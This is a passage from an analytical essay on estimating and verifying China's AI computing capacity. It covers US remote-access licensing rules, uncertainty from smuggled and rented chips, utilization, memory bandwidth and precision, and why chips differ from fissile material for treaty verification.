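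The threshold also applies to linked data centres that share work, which makes it harder to avoid by splitting a cluster. Suppliers must obtain records of the data centres' checks on who owns their customers. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, and that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. These records could help measure rented compute, but a Chinese customer could still hide behind a foreign company.

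### How much a factory count would leave unknown

By ChinaTalk's figures, 68 percent of China's usable compute comes from imports, smuggling and renting. A perfect factory count would also do little to narrow the range for the total, because smuggled and rented chips account for most of the uncertainty. ChinaTalk calculates that range by adding up the low estimates for all four sources, then the high estimates. Removing the error in the domestic estimate would narrow the range by 18 percent. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, the improvement is only about 5 percent.

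The actual improvement would be even smaller. ChinaTalk attributes the wide range for domestic chips largely to the difficulty of converting them to H100-equivalents, which a more accurate chip count would not solve.

But the domestic share is growing. Adding the third case in the forecast table to ChinaTalk's estimate of the stock raises the share from 32 to 45 percent by the end of 2026. If the new US rule ended all renting, the share would be 61 percent. If Huawei then made 900,000 H100-equivalents a year for two more years and no foreign chips arrived, it would reach 76 percent.

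Counting factory output would not reduce the uncertainty about foreign chips already in China. Epoch's range for smuggled compute is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, which is more than Huawei is likely to make in 2026. A factory count would take much longer to become a good measure of China's total compute than of how fast that compute was growing.

### From chips to useful computing

A chip's peak rate describes what it could do if all its arithmetic units were always busy. The number of operations that a group of chips actually completes is

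operations = N × r × u × t

where N is the number of chips, r is the peak rate, u is the share of that rate they achieve (their utilization) and t is how long they run. A factory count gives N, and the design of the chip gives r. Neither u nor t can be read from production records.

Some chips are not yet running because their owners are still installing them. Epoch AI assumes a three-month delay between sale and operation, so only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would have been running.

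Software has a large effect on utilization. Huawei's programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. If better software raised utilization from 20 to 30 percent, the same Ascends would do 50 percent more work.

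The connections between chips matter too, because a large model runs on many chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips, each of which can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others. Data leaving the rack travels at only 100 gigabytes a second per chip. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by joining more of them, with 384 in its CloudMatrix system and 8,192 in a system due in late 2026. In the larger system, distant chips share connections that can become congested. Its performance will depend on how well the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei doesn't publish the measurements that would show this.

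Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, ranks the same chips differently from peak arithmetic.

| Chip | Peak arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 3.35 |
| Huawei 910C | 0.79 | 3.2 |
| Huawei 950DT | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Huawei 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export rules, and ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of them. They equal about 224,000 H100s in arithmetic but 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. Huawei's 910Bs and 910Cs together supply three times as much arithmetic as the H20s but only about half as much bandwidth. The bandwidth comparison assumes that the 910B, which has half as many memory stacks as the 910C, has half its bandwidth. Epoch AI considers H100-equivalents most accurate for training, which arithmetic usually limits.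 Generating answers from a trained model depends more on bandwidth, so a count of Chinese-made chips would miss a larger share of China's capacity for that work than for training.

The total also depends on numerical precision. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits if their circuits support the format. Epoch's figure of 0.79 for the 910C is for sixteen-bit numbers. On an eight-bit program, the H100 would double its speed but the 910C would not, so a 910C would count as about 0.4 of an H100. Huawei's output for 2026 would then be about 710,000 H100-equivalents instead of 880,000.

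Official figures can be ambiguous in the same way. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 800,000 H100s if the figure is for operations on eight-bit numbers, or about 1.6 million if it is for sixteen-bit ones.

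Better algorithms can let a country do more with the same chips. If researchers halved every year the computing needed for a given result (again, a round number), then after three years the same chips could do what would have taken eight times as many at the start.

### Where the comparison with fissile material fails

An accelerator that has trained a banned model is physically the same as one that has answered customers' questions, so examining a chip does not show how it was used. A uranium sample, by contrast, can reveal what an enrichment plant is for, because the fuel for most power reactors contains only 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, far below the level used in weapons. A state can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, which it cannot do with plutonium.

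The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a weapon, but there is no equivalent fixed number of chips. Completing 10^24 operations would take 16 H100s two years or 32 H100s one year, and a better algorithm could reduce the number of chips needed in either case.

Chips also age much faster than fissile material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, whereas accelerators wear out and newer models overtake them. China bought roughly 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the controls of October 2022, but their combined computing power equals that of only about 62,000 H100s. One B200, a Blackwell chip, can do the work of eight A100s. Gaps in old records are therefore less serious for chips than they were for Soviet plutonium.

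Even so, a ceiling on a country's total chips limits the largest project it could run. If all 2.8 million H100-equivalents worked together for four months at the efficiency implied by Scher and colleagues' figures, they would complete about 3 × 10^28 operations. At peak speed, which no real project reaches, they would complete about 6 × 10^28. Such a ceiling could help to show whether China was able to match the largest American projects, though it has to include smuggled and rented chips. It gives almost no evidence of whether China is obeying a limit on training runs, because the lower figure is still 30 times a limit of 10^27 operations and 30,000 times the 10^24 in the draft treaty.

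Verifying such a limit would require following the chips after they leave the factory. Location checks would show whether each chip was at the location its owner had declared. Data-centre inspections would show how many chips a site had and how they were connected. Workload verification would show whether those chips were training a model and how many operations the training run had used.
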